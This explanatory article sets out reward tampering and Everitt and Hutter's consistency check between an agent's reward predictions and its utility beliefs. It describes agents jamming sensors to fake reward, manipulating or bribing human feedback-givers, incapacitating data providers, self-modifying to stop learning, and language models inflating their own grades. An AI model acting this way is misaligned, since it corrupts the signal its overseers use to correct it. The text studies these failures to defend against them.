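# Consistency between an agent's reward predictions and its beliefs about true utility, as a check on reward tampering

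## What is reward tampering, and why give an agent two beliefs about reward?

Reward tampering happens when an artificial agent changes its reward signal, or the process that produces the signal, instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to choose actions that bring as much reward as possible. The method is useful when designers cannot write down exactly what they want, because they only have to give reward in proportion to how pleased they are with the results. But the agent ends up pursuing the number, which it receives through sensors and software that a capable agent may be able to alter.

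*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates reward tampering with a chess player that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. These rewards are enough to make a moderately intelligent player try to win. A much more intelligent player would realise that it can alter its sensors to report a reward of 1 forever, whatever the position on the board. Everitt and Hutter call this wireheading. The term goes back to an experiment that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the rats kept pressing the button and forgot to eat and sleep.

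Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" only for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. The term excludes cases where the process works as built but the agent exploits a badly chosen rule. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give a simple example of a bad rule. Designers who want a robot to explore reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and it soon learns to turn in circles, although nothing is wrong with its reward signal. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, separate the two problems because a bad rule needs to be replaced with a better one, while preventing tampering requires a design that keeps the agent from controlling its own reward.

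### From action to observed reward

In Everitt and Hutter's model, the agent's action leads to a state of the world, which includes the positions of the chess pieces and the condition of the agent's sensors. A principal, the person or program the agent should serve, looks at the state and emits a reward equal to what the state is worth. In the chess example, the principal is a judge who emits 1 when the agent has won, −1 when it has lost and 0 otherwise. The agent never directly sees this number, called the inner reward. The number it receives is called the observed reward.

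Between the two stands the delusion function, the part of the state that turns inner reward into observed reward. Write u* for the true utility function, the rule that assigns each state its value to the principal. In a state s the principal emits u*(s), and the agent observes

r = d(u*(s)),

where d is the delusion function of that state. When the signal is intact, d is the identity: it returns whatever number goes in, so observed and inner reward are equal. Everitt and Hutter call such a state non-delusional. Once the chess player has jammed its sensor, d returns 1 for every input, and a loss that the judge marks as −1 arrives as 1. A single action can change the board and the delusion function together, since both belong to the state.

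In this model, inner reward equals true utility by definition, so the principal never makes a mistake. This simplification leaves no separate way to represent a judge whom the agent has fooled with a fake board.

### Agents that maximise reward

Whether an agent has any reason to change d depends on what it maximises. A reward maximiser ranks its actions by the observed reward it expects from them, so it values a sensor jammed to report victories as much as a long run of real ones.

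Ring and Orseau put this into mathematics in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before they reach it, and asked when an agent would use one. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let p be the agent's probability that its world contains such a box, and let m be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. An agent that programs the box to output 1 can count on at least p. An agent that ignores the box can expect at most p × m + (1 − p) × 1, a generous figure that grants it full reward in every world without a box. Using the box comes out ahead once

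p > 1 / (2 − m).

For an agent that honestly earns half the maximum reward, the threshold for p is two thirds. For one that earns 0.9 of the maximum, it is about 91 per cent. The threshold rises with the agent's skill at the task, but it stays below 1 unless the agent earns perfect reward. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make p as high as needed. They present this as an argument rather than a theorem.

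Africa and Ting prove a version in which the agent knows that tampering will work. Suppose a tampering action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while every honest action yields at most c on average, where c < 1. Then tampering beats any honest action by at least 1 − c, however heavily the agent discounts the future. Trained systems can fail in this way too. Small language models inflated their own grades when Africa and Ting used those grades as reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave standard learners an easy tampering action, and they solved a maze task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

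Replacing reward with another objective does not always stop an agent from using the box. Ring and Orseau tried three alternatives. An agent that seeks a goal also uses the box if the goal is a pattern in its observations, because the box can display that pattern. An agent that tries to predict its own inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks new knowledge leaves the box alone, because it would learn little from outputs it had programmed itself. The weakness comes from judging success by incoming data that the agent can write itself.

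### Agents with a hand-written utility function

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent compute utility from a model of its environment, inferred from its past actions and observations, rather than from a reward signal. A chess-playing agent, for example, assigns 1 to states in which it has won and −1 to states in which it has lost. Jamming the reward sensor doesn't change the position on the board, so it doesn't increase the agent's utility. Everitt and Hutter compare a reward maximiser to someone who would enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that offers perfect pleasant delusions but leaves its user useless to the real world, and a utility agent to someone who would refuse.

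In Hibbard's first example, the environment consists of three on-off variables that run through a repeating cycle, with a 1 per cent chance at each step of an unexpected flip. The agent can see two of the variables and earns utility whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite the two readings with any values, but it leaves them alone because losing track of the flips would make its guesses worse and lower its expected utility. Hibbard says plainly that this is a demonstration by two small examples. The incentive to keep the readings accurate also depends on the uncertainty, since an agent that has already learned the right model of a fully predictable world no longer needs to observe it.

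The harder problem is writing down the utility function. The agent learns its model after the designers have finished, so they have to describe what they care about in terms that will match something in a model they haven't seen. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. If the description matches nothing, or several things, the agent fails or keeps searching. Everitt and Hutter add that many real tasks have vague aims, such as making people happy, and that an agent built from a neural network may represent the world in a form its designers can't read. The problem can arise even in chess, where the rules are completely known, because an agent that can reach its own sensors has to model much more than the board.

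A written utility function can also be wrong. If it values a state by the reward the agent observes there, the agent tampers just as a reward maximiser does. The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this requirement but replies that an agent without an accurate model has much simpler ways to fail, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

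### Agents that learn what to value

A third design is meant to combine the convenience of reward with the good behaviour of a utility agent. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that hold probabilities over many possible utility functions and revise them from experience. The online essay *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. The drone gives equal weight to two utility functions, one that values going to the home and one that values going to the workplace. Under these weights both trips are equally good, and giving up a little utility to find out where the customer is would seem pointless. The drone sees the benefit only if it judges each plan by the utility function it will hold after learning the answer. A value learner therefore has to take its own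 future beliefs about utility into account, which is also the source of the danger.

Such an agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its probability for a hypothesis before some piece of evidence is the prior, and its probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is

posterior = prior × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (overall probability of the evidence).

An example from Everitt and Hutter supplies numbers. A chess player considers two utility functions. Both give a neutral position the value 0. The ordinary one gives a lost game −1, and the perverse one gives a lost game 1. The player's prior is 2/3 for the ordinary function and 1/3 for the perverse one. Suppose it loses a game and observes a reward of 1. The perverse function predicted that reward with certainty and the ordinary function ruled it out, so the posterior of the perverse function is

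(1/3 × 1) ÷ (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1.

If the player had observed −1, the same sum would have given 0. Evidence is usually less decisive than this, but here each hypothesis determines the reward exactly.

Suppose that before the game, the player considers losing on purpose with its sensor intact. It expects to see 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Its average posterior for the perverse function is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3, the same as its prior. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that this holds for Bayesian agents in general. An agent can expect evidence to change its beliefs, but not in a particular direction on average. Losing on purpose has an expected value of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, so the player prefers the neutral position, which is worth 0.

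The result reverses if the player has access to its sensor. It can lose the game and jam the sensor at 1, which guarantees that it will observe a reward of 1. Because it treats the reward as accurate, it will then become convinced that the perverse function is the true one, and under that function the lost game is worth 1. Since 1 is more than 0, the player loses on purpose and falsifies the evidence about whether losing was good. This makes its goal easier to achieve, even though it never set out to maximise reward.

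Replacing the reward with richer evidence does not obviously help. Armstrong points out that an agent that learns values by asking people questions could ask when they are tired, phrase its questions to get the answers it wants, bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. The sandwich essay suggests a test for designs in which humans supply the updates. Such a design has a problem if the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains.

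### Two questions about one state

The chess player used one set of probabilities to predict its reward and another to interpret it. When it planned to jam the sensor, it predicted a reward of 1 with certainty, but it then learned from that reward as if the sensor were working, in which case a reward of 1 had only a 1/3 chance. The rule that the average posterior equals the prior holds only if an agent uses the same probabilities for both.

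One fix would be for the agent to detect that its sensor is jammed and ignore the reading. But designers would need a way to find the delusion function inside the agent's representation of the world, which is very hard if the agent represents the world with a neural network. Everitt and Hutter instead kept both sets of probabilities and had the agent compare them.

Everitt and Hutter give the agent separate beliefs about what reward it will observe in a state and what that state is worth. The predictive model, B, gives the probabilities of which state will follow an action and what reward the agent will observe in each state. Reinforcement learners that plan with a world model already have something similar. The utility belief, C, assigns probabilities to the possible true utility functions, and these imply probabilities for the inner reward in each state. In the chess example, B and C both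 assign a probability of 1/3 to a reward of 1 after a lost game when the sensor works. When the sensor is jammed, B assigns that reward a probability of 1, while C still assigns it 1/3.

The agent can detect such a gap from its own probabilities, without a list of forbidden movements or labels showing which states have a corrupted signal. The gap is informative only if B and C agree wherever the signal is intact, which Everitt and Hutter assume.

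## What does the consistency assumption say?

The consistency assumption is a condition on the predictive model B and the utility belief C. Everitt and Hutter state it for a simple setting in which the agent takes one action, reaches one state and receives one reward.

### The predictive model

B has two parts. B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a will lead to state s, and B(r | s) is its probability of observing reward r in state s. (The vertical bar means "given".) Multiplying them gives the probability that an action leads to a particular state and a particular reward:

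B(r, s | a) = B(s | a) × B(r | s).

Suppose a chess-playing agent thinks that a move has a 60 per cent chance of winning the game, and that a win has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a reward of 1. It then gives a probability of 54 per cent to both winning and seeing that reward.

A state includes the agent's sensors, so a lost game with a working sensor and a lost game with a jammed one are different states, and B can predict different rewards for them. A reward maximiser plans with B alone, so it tampers when it finds a state with a jammed sensor in which B(1 | s) is close to 1.

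### The utility belief

C begins with a set of candidate utility functions and a prior C(u), the weight the agent gives to each candidate u before it sees any reward. Every candidate assigns exactly one value to each state. To find the probability that a state is truly worth r, the agent adds up the weights of all the candidates that give it that value:

C(r | s) = the sum of C(u) over every u for which u(s) = r.

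Suppose four candidates have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first and third assign the value 1 to a position s. Then C(1 | s) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. For the player that considered losing on purpose, the same calculation gives a probability of 2/3 that a lost game has value −1 and 1/3 that it has value 1.

Everitt and Hutter also assume that C(u) doesn't depend on the state. The agent learns nothing about which utility function is the true one by reaching a state, and only the reward it then observes can change the weights. This is why jamming a sensor changes B's prediction but not C's. If the candidate utility functions depend on the position on the board and not on the sensor, C(r | s) is the same for a lost game whether the sensor works or not.

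In slides for a talk on the paper, Everitt and Hutter call B the "physics" distribution and C the "ethics" distribution.

### The assumption

Write d for the delusion function of state s, as before. Everitt and Hutter assume that

if d is the identity, then B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r.

This is Assumption 4 in their paper. On both sides, r is the same number, but the two probabilities concern different events. B(1 | s) is the probability that the agent receives a 1, and C(1 | s) is the probability that the principal emits a 1. When the signal is intact, the agent receives the number the principal emitted, so an agent with a single coherent view of the situation would consider both events equally likely. But B and C are separate beliefs, and their definitions don't guarantee that they agree, so designers have to build the agreement in. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this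 reliably.

The assumption doesn't require either belief to be accurate. A player that gives the perverse function a weight of 1/3 satisfies the assumption if it also assigns probability 1/3 to receiving a reward of 1 after a lost game, even if the judge would never give that reward. Both beliefs contain the same mistake about chess, which the player can correct by observing rewards.

Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess player that has no idea which positions count as wins. C then gives each possible reward the same probability, which is 1/3 if the rewards are −1, 0 and 1. The player would have this belief if, for instance, it gave equal weight to every way of assigning the three values to the positions, since each position gets each value in a third of those assignments. The table compares C with B for one position and three conditions of the sensor.

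| Reward | C | B, sensor intact | B, sensor stuck at 1 | B, sensor stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

With the sensor stuck at 1, the player can predict its reward perfectly while knowing nothing about what the position is worth.

The last column shows why the assumption covers each reward separately and not just the average. A sensor stuck at 0 produces an average reward of 0, and the average under C is also 0 because −1 and 1 are equally likely. An agent that compared only averages would notice no difference, even though the probabilities differ for all three rewards.

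The gap also depends on how confident the agent already is about the state's value. If candidate utility functions with 95 per cent of the weight assign a position the value 1, a sensor stuck at 1 raises the probability of that reward only from 0.95 to 1. Everitt and Hutter's chess example therefore works best for an agent that is still very uncertain about the values of positions.

### What a mismatch proves

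Under the consistency assumption, B and C give every reward the same probability in any state where the reward signal is intact. So if they give different probabilities to even one reward in some state, the signal there is not intact, and the state's delusion function can't be the identity.

The proof holds only if the assumption does. Suppose that B comes from long experience of chess and predicts a reward of 1 in a certain position with probability 0.9. C comes from a prior that the agent's designers never adjusted, and it assigns the same reward a probability of 1/3. B and C differ even though the sensor works perfectly, so an agent that relied on the assumption would wrongly conclude that something had interfered with the signal.

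Agreement between B and C doesn't prove that the signal is intact. The assumption places no condition on states where it isn't, so B and C can agree there by coincidence. In the earlier example with two candidates, both the ordinary and the perverse function give a neutral position the value 0, so C is certain of a reward of 0 there. If the player jams its sensor at 0, B is certain of the same reward. The two beliefs match, even though the sensor would now report 0 whatever the judge emitted. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge in a note that an agent can tamper and still pass the check. They argue that it has no incentive to do so, which their main theorem is meant to establish, and that accidental tampering is usually implausible.

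Agreement can also result from ignorance. If B doesn't foresee that a certain movement will jam the sensor, it will predict the same rewards as before, and no gap will appear. This case is less worrying as far as incentives go, because an agent that doesn't foresee the effect on its reward has no reason to choose the movement for that effect. It may still make the movement for some other reason.

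### Consistency-preserving actions

So far the comparison applies to states, but an agent chooses actions, and it may be unsure which state an action will bring about. Everitt and Hutter therefore call an action a consistency-preserving, or CP, if for every reward r and every state s,

B(s | a) > 0 implies B(r | s) = C(r | s).

B and C must agree about every reward in every state that the agent thinks the action could lead to, however unlikely that state is. For example, a move is not CP if it has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the sensor alone and a 0.1 per cent chance of jamming it in a way that makes B and C disagree.

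The slides apply the definition to an agent that doesn't know whether people prefer cake or death. It gives a weight of 0.5 to a utility function that values cake at 1 and death at 0, and 0.5 to one that does the reverse. It can bake a cake, kill a person, or kill a person and also fix its reward at 1. The table lists the probability of a reward of 1 for each action.

| Action | B | C | CP? |
|---|---|---|---|
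| Bake a cake | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Kill a person | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Kill a person and fix the reward at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no |

The definition rules out the third action but permits the second. Whether an action is CP depends on whether the agent expects the reward to be good evidence about what people want, not on how harmful the action is. An agent with these beliefs has no reason to prefer cake to killing until it has learned more. Either the prior C(u) must prevent the harm, or someone must teach the agent before it can do damage.

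Everitt and Hutter would ideally have the agent take only actions that it expects to leave the signal intact. Under Assumption 4, all such actions are CP, so restricting the agent to CP actions never rules out an action that it is sure will leave the signal alone. However, the restriction is weaker than the ideal because it also allows actions that damage the signal without creating a mismatch.

### Why test for agreement?

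Everitt and Hutter settle for the weaker condition because designers may be unable to find the delusion function in the agent's own description of a state. Even then, designers can put the state into the agent's two beliefs and compare the resulting probabilities.

To test an action, the agent first uses B(s | a) to find the states that could follow. For each pair of such a state and a possible reward, it then looks up B(r | s) and calculates C(r | s) by adding up the relevant prior weights. It rejects the action if the two numbers differ for any of these pairs.

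Everitt presented the idea at a 2016 colloquium hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, and the Future of Humanity Institute. According to the abstract in MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on preference specification* (2016), designers don't have to specify which actions count as tampering. This matters most for an agent more capable than its designers, which could find ways to tamper that they hadn't thought to forbid.

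The test is easy to implement when the agent's model of the world is small. Everitt and Hutter describe it as easy in any agent whose beliefs designers can query, but in a detailed model, an action could lead to an enormous number of states. The definition covers all of them, so checking only a sample could miss a mismatch.

### What designers have to supply

Everitt and Hutter list several "non-assumptions", which are things their design does not require. Designers don't have to predict which sequences of limb movements would corrupt the agent's sensory data. They also don't need a way to extract from the agent's internal state whether it believes it has modified its sensors. According to the slides, designers also don't have to make the agent pursue inner reward directly, which would mean tying its goal to a quantity it never observes.

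Designers must supply B and a prior C(u) over a set of utility functions such that the resulting C(r | s) satisfies Assumption 4. This is easier in one respect than designing Hibbard's utility agent, because designers don't have to identify the single correct utility function in advance.

The task is harder than the short list suggests because the assumption covers every state with an intact signal, and designers may not be able to tell which states those are. That uncertainty was the reason for testing agreement. Everitt and Hutter propose working from a few states where designers know the signal is intact, but they leave open how to specify a consistent C(u) robustly.

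Their design also relies on Assumption 6, that the agent has at least one CP action. Without it, an agent restricted to CP actions would have nothing to choose from. Everitt and Hutter think it plausible that doing nothing would often qualify. But if the sensor is jammed at 1 before the agent acts, and the agent cannot repair it, every action, including doing nothing, may lead to a state where B and C disagree.

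The assumption can also fail because of how an agent represents uncertainty. Many learned models assign every outcome at least a tiny probability. With such a model, every action could lead to every state, so a single state with a mismatch would rule out all the actions. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could be relaxed to hold on average over the possible states instead of in each one, and whether their results would still hold if B and C were only approximately equal. They leave both questions to later work.

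## Why does barring inconsistent actions remove the incentive to tamper?

Everitt and Hutter call their approach value reinforcement learning (VRL) because the agent uses reward to learn a utility function. They define two agents that value actions in the same way. The unconstrained agent may take any action, while the CP-VRL agent may take only consistency-preserving (CP) actions, so any difference between their choices comes from the constraint.

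### How a VRL agent values an action

Before acting, a VRL agent works out what it would come to believe. For each state that an action could lead to, and each reward it could observe there, the agent updates its utility belief as if that reward had arrived. It then values the state under the updated belief and averages the results, using the probabilities in its predictive model:

V(a) = the sum over every s, r and u of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s).

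The third factor, C(u | s, r), is the posterior weight of the candidate utility function u after the agent observes reward r in state s. Bayes' rule gives

C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) ÷ C(r | s),

where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u assigns the value r to the state and 0 if it doesn't. Observing a reward therefore eliminates every candidate that assigns the state a different value. The weights of the remaining candidates grow in proportion until they add up to 1.

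Ideally, the agent should update on the inner reward, which the true utility function determines. But the agent never sees the inner reward, so Everitt and Hutter use the observed reward instead. This lets the agent tamper with its own evidence.

### Learning utility from reward doesn't help by itself

Without the constraint, a VRL agent and a reward maximiser value actions identically (Lemma 27 in the paper), so they have the same incentive to tamper. This holds even though the VRL agent cares about true utility and uses reward only as evidence.

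Take the earlier example of four candidates with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, of which only the first and third assign the value 1 to a position. If the agent observes a reward of 1 there, the second and fourth candidates drop out, and the weights of the other two grow to 2/3 and 1/3. The agent now values the position at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1. Different starting weights would give the same answer, because every candidate that survives a reward of 1 values the position at 1. In general,

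the sum over every u of C(u | s, r) × u(s) = r.

Putting r into the value function in place of this sum leaves

V(a) = the sum over every s and r of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r,

which is the expected observed reward. The unconstrained agent takes a detour through utility functions and ends up with the number a reward maximiser would have calculated directly.

The calculation divides by C(r | s), so it works only if C gives a positive probability to every reward that has one under B. The lemma doesn't state this condition. Suppose the chess player reaches a neutral position, which both of its candidate utility functions value at 0, and jams its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 then has probability 1 under B and probability 0 under C, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. The expected reward is 1, but the VRL value is undefined until designers decide how the agent should treat an observation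 it had ruled out. CP actions never cause this problem, because B and C give every reward the same probability when the agent takes them.

### The proof through beliefs

Everitt and Hutter first prove that an agent can't expect a consistency-preserving (CP) action to shift its belief about the true utility function in any particular direction. They call an action "expected ethics preserving" if, in every state it could lead to, the average posterior weight of each candidate utility function equals its prior weight. This condition is a version of Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics.

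For a candidate u and a state s, the average posterior weight is

the sum over every r of B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) ÷ C(r | s).

If the action is CP, B(r | s) equals C(r | s), and the two cancel, leaving C(u) multiplied by the sum of C(r | s, u) over every reward. That sum is 1 because each candidate assigns exactly one value to the state. The average posterior weight therefore equals the prior, C(u) (Lemma 13).

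The main result, Theorem 14, follows in one step. In the value function, u(s) doesn't depend on the reward, so the agent can average the posterior over rewards before it multiplies by u(s). For a CP action, that average is the prior, and the value function becomes

V(a) = the sum over every s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula for a CP action's value. Such an action can have a high value only if it leads to states that the agent already expects to be good, and the agent can't raise that value by arranging what its sensor will report. The formula is the same as that of a utility agent whose utility function is the average of all the candidates, weighted by C(u). For this reason, Everitt and Hutter claim only that the CP-VRL agent avoids tampering in the same sense as a utility agent. If some of the candidates assign value to a corrupted signal,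 the average can too.

### The gain from tampering

There is a shorter way to prove the theorem, which also shows how large the incentive is before the constraint removes it. For any state, compare two averages: the mean reward under B, which is what the agent expects to observe, and the mean reward under C, which is what it currently expects the state to be worth. By Lemma 27, the unconstrained agent values the state at the mean under B. The gain from tampering is therefore

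gain(s) = mean reward under B − mean reward under C,

and the value of an action splits into two parts:

V(a) = the sum over every s of B(s | a) × (mean under C + gain(s)).

For a consistency-preserving (CP) action, the agent's reward predictions (B) and its beliefs about true utility (C) give every reward the same probability. The expected reward is therefore the same under both, so the agent gains nothing by tampering. The action's value then depends only on the expected utility of the resulting state, as in Theorem 14.

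The agent's gain from tampering depends on what it already believes. If it considers −1, 0 and 1 equally likely to be the position's true utility, it expects 0 on average, so a sensor stuck at 1 brings a gain of 1 − 0 = 1. If it is 95 per cent sure that the position is worth 1 and gives the other 5 per cent to 0, the same sensor brings a gain of only 0.05. When the agent's reward prediction is close to its belief about true utility, the mismatch is hard to detect, but the agent also has little to gain from it.

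This relationship also limits the gain when B and C match only approximately. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gain can't exceed the sum of the absolute differences between the two beliefs. With three possible rewards and a difference of at most 0.01 for each, the gain is at most 0.03. A gain this small could still decide the agent's choice if its honest options were almost equally good.

Equal means would be enough to remove the gain, so the CP condition is stricter than the incentive result requires. The extra strictness prevents tampering that would give the agent misleading evidence about true utility. In the earlier case of a sensor stuck at 0 and a player with no idea which positions count as wins, the means match and tampering brings no gain, but the observed 0 would make the player certain that the position was worth 0, whatever its true value.

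The proof through beliefs also covers evidence that has no mean, such as a person's actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers what people want from what they do, and in one form of apprenticeship learning, it asks them what it should do. Everitt and Hutter fit both into their framework by letting r stand for a person's action or recommendation, and C(r | s, u) for the probability that someone with utility function u would produce it. The cancellation in Lemma 13 still works because it only requires these probabilities to add up to 1 for each candidate utility function. Everitt and Hutter expect that designers could adapt the constraint to both methods, which otherwise give agents a similar reason to manipulate their evidence.

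### The chess example without the constraint

The chess player that considered losing on purpose comes from Example 18 in the paper. It chooses between a neutral position and a lost one, and it can also set its sensor to convert the judge's rewards in any way. It predicts the results of both choices with certainty. As before, it gives a weight of 2/3 to the ordinary utility function, which is the true one, and 1/3 to the perverse one. The two functions differ only on a lost game, to which the ordinary one assigns −1 and the perverse one 1.

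Comparing B with C requires B's prediction for each setting of the sensor. An appendix to the paper describes how to build a predictive model from C by taking C's probability for each inner reward and passing that reward through the delusion function. In the lost position, C gives an inner reward of −1 a probability of 2/3 and an inner reward of 1 a probability of 1/3, so the mean is −1/3. The table shows B's resulting predictions for four settings.

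| Sensor in the lost position | B(−1) | B(0) | B(1) | Mean under B | Mean under B − mean under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Stuck at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Stuck at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sign flipped | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The unconstrained player loses on purpose and jams the sensor at 1, because it values that plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0. The loss contributes −1/3 to the plan's value and tampering contributes 4/3.

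Everitt and Hutter give the neutral position a value of 0 for every sensor setting because both candidate utility functions assign it 0. But in the neutral position with the sensor stuck at 1, Bayes' rule breaks down and Lemma 27 doesn't apply. A plain reward maximiser would be equally willing to jam its sensor in either position. On Everitt and Hutter's figures, the VRL player strictly prefers to lose, because a candidate utility function would justify the reward only in a lost game. In this example, an agent that learns values from a signal it can corrupt does worse than one that only maximises the signal.

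### The chess example with the constraint

Example 19 applies the consistency-preserving (CP) constraint to the same player. Everitt and Hutter state that the intact, stuck-at-0 and sign-flipped sensor settings are all CP in both positions. They explain that the two altered settings preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for each utility function. Applying their definition to the probabilities in the table gives a different result.

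In the lost position, both altered settings fail the consistency check. With the sensor stuck at 0, the probability of a reward of 0 is 1 under B but 0 under C. With the sign flipped, the probability of a reward of 1 is 2/3 under B but only 1/3 under C. In the neutral position, both settings pass. The judge is certain to emit 0 under C, and both settings leave a 0 unchanged, so a reward of 0 is also certain under B. A sensor stuck at 1 fails in both positions.

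The difference matters because a player that could flip the sign would still want to tamper. It would expect to observe 1 with probability 2/3 after a loss, and each time it did, it would conclude that the perverse function was the true one. Its average posterior for that function would be 2/3, twice the prior. It would value the loss at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, more than the 0 it could get from the neutral position. The CP condition prevents this by excluding the action, so the mistake in the example doesn't affect Theorem 14.

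Flipping the sign does pass the check in the lost position if the two candidates have equal weight, since 1 and −1 are then equally likely before and after the flip. This fits Everitt and Hutter's report that, in their computer experiment, actions that inverted the reward usually failed the check because the prior was asymmetric.

With the correct list of CP actions, the player can lose only if its sensor reports 1 and −1 accurately. By Theorem 14, losing is then worth −1/3, the mean under C, and the neutral position is worth 0. So the player chooses the neutral position, as Everitt and Hutter conclude.

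A sensor setting converts each of three possible rewards into one of three possible readings, so there are 27 settings and, with two positions, 54 combinations of position and setting. Of these, 12 are consistency-preserving (CP), nine in the neutral position and three in the lost one. Ten of the 12 involve tampering, but they change only the readings for rewards that the player is certain the judge won't emit, so the reading that the player expects stays the same.

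The nine CP actions in the neutral position all have a value of 0, so the value function gives the player no reason to leave its sensor alone. Everitt and Hutter argue that tampering normally takes deliberate effort that the agent could spend on something else, so an agent that gains nothing from tampering is unlikely to do it. They add that altering a signal can never make it more informative (the data processing inequality), and they expect the agent to prefer better information. But that preference could break the tie only if the agent had later choices to make, and in the setting of Theorem 14 it acts only once.

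### How the agent still learns

An agent limited to CP actions can still change its mind. A CP action leaves the posterior equal to the prior only on average over the rewards the agent might observe, so observing a particular reward can still change the agent's belief. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to open the door shouldn't change your belief about whether there is any milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering would be like opening the door while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

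For instance, a chess player that loses with its sensor intact will become certain of one of the two utility functions, but it can't know beforehand which one.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this in their slides with the agent that doesn't know whether people prefer cake or death. Without the constraint, it kills a person, fixes its reward at 1 and becomes certain that killing was right. With the constraint, it chooses arbitrarily between baking a cake and killing a person, and either way it learns from the reward which one people prefer. If it kills someone, it receives a reward of 0 and learns that people prefer cake, but only after doing the harm.

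These lessons are correct only if the observed reward equals the inner reward, as Everitt and Hutter assume when they substitute one for the other. To justify the substitution, they also assume that the signal stays intact unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. Theorem 14 shows that the CP-VRL agent has no incentive to do so. If it therefore leaves the signal alone, the two rewards are equal and the agent was right to update on the one it observed. The argument isn't circular, because the theorem describes how an agent with this updating rule will value its actions, whether or not the rule leads to true beliefs. However, the assumption about the signal rules out accidents and interference by other people, and the theorem covers neither.

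### Why not simply maximise utility under the current belief?

Theorem 14 suggests a simpler design, in which the agent maximises the final formula directly. It would value each state by its current beliefs about utility and ignore the reward it expects to observe. If the candidate utility functions depend only on the position on the board, jamming the sensor adds nothing to this value. The agent would need neither the CP condition nor the consistency assumption.

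Barring inconsistent actions removes the incentive to tamper when the agent takes a single action. Everitt and Hutter reject the approach because of problems that arise when the agent acts repeatedly. If the agent's belief about utility stays fixed, it never learns. If the belief changes after each reward, the average utility function that the agent maximises changes too, and an agent that can foresee this change has a reason to prevent it.

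Suppose that, before a game, the judge offers to tell the chess player which of its two utility functions is the true one. By its current belief, a neutral position is worth 0 and a loss is worth −1/3. With probability 2/3 the judge will name the ordinary function, and the player will go on to choose the neutral position, as it would have done anyway. With probability 1/3 the judge will name the perverse function, and the player will then lose on purpose. Judged by its current average utility function, accepting the offer is worth

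2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1/3) = −1/9,

so the player would rather not know. A player that judges each outcome by the belief it will hold at the time reaches the opposite conclusion. It values the offer at 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 and accepts.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study this conflict in agents that can rewrite themselves. In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers that a bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They prove that an agent will avoid harmful changes if it judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour. Such a chess player leaves the bug alone because its future self would no longer try to win. But if new evidence would change the agent's utility function, the same reasoning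 makes it want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) considers agents with a reward predictor, a component that learns from data how much reward a course of events deserves. If an agent scores its plans using only the data it already has, and foresees that new data will change its goal, it could protect that goal by incapacitating whoever provides the data. It may also steal even though it has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, if its reward predictor hasn't yet received the data to learn this, because its current score ignores the correction it could have predicted. Scoring plans with the future, updated predictor solves both problems, but it gives the agent a reason to corrupt the data used for the update.

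The CP-VRL agent scores its actions by its future beliefs about the true utility, so it has no reason to resist learning. Barring inconsistent actions removes what it could gain by corrupting the evidence. The simple formula in Theorem 14 describes the value of the actions that are still allowed, but it isn't the goal that designers give the agent.

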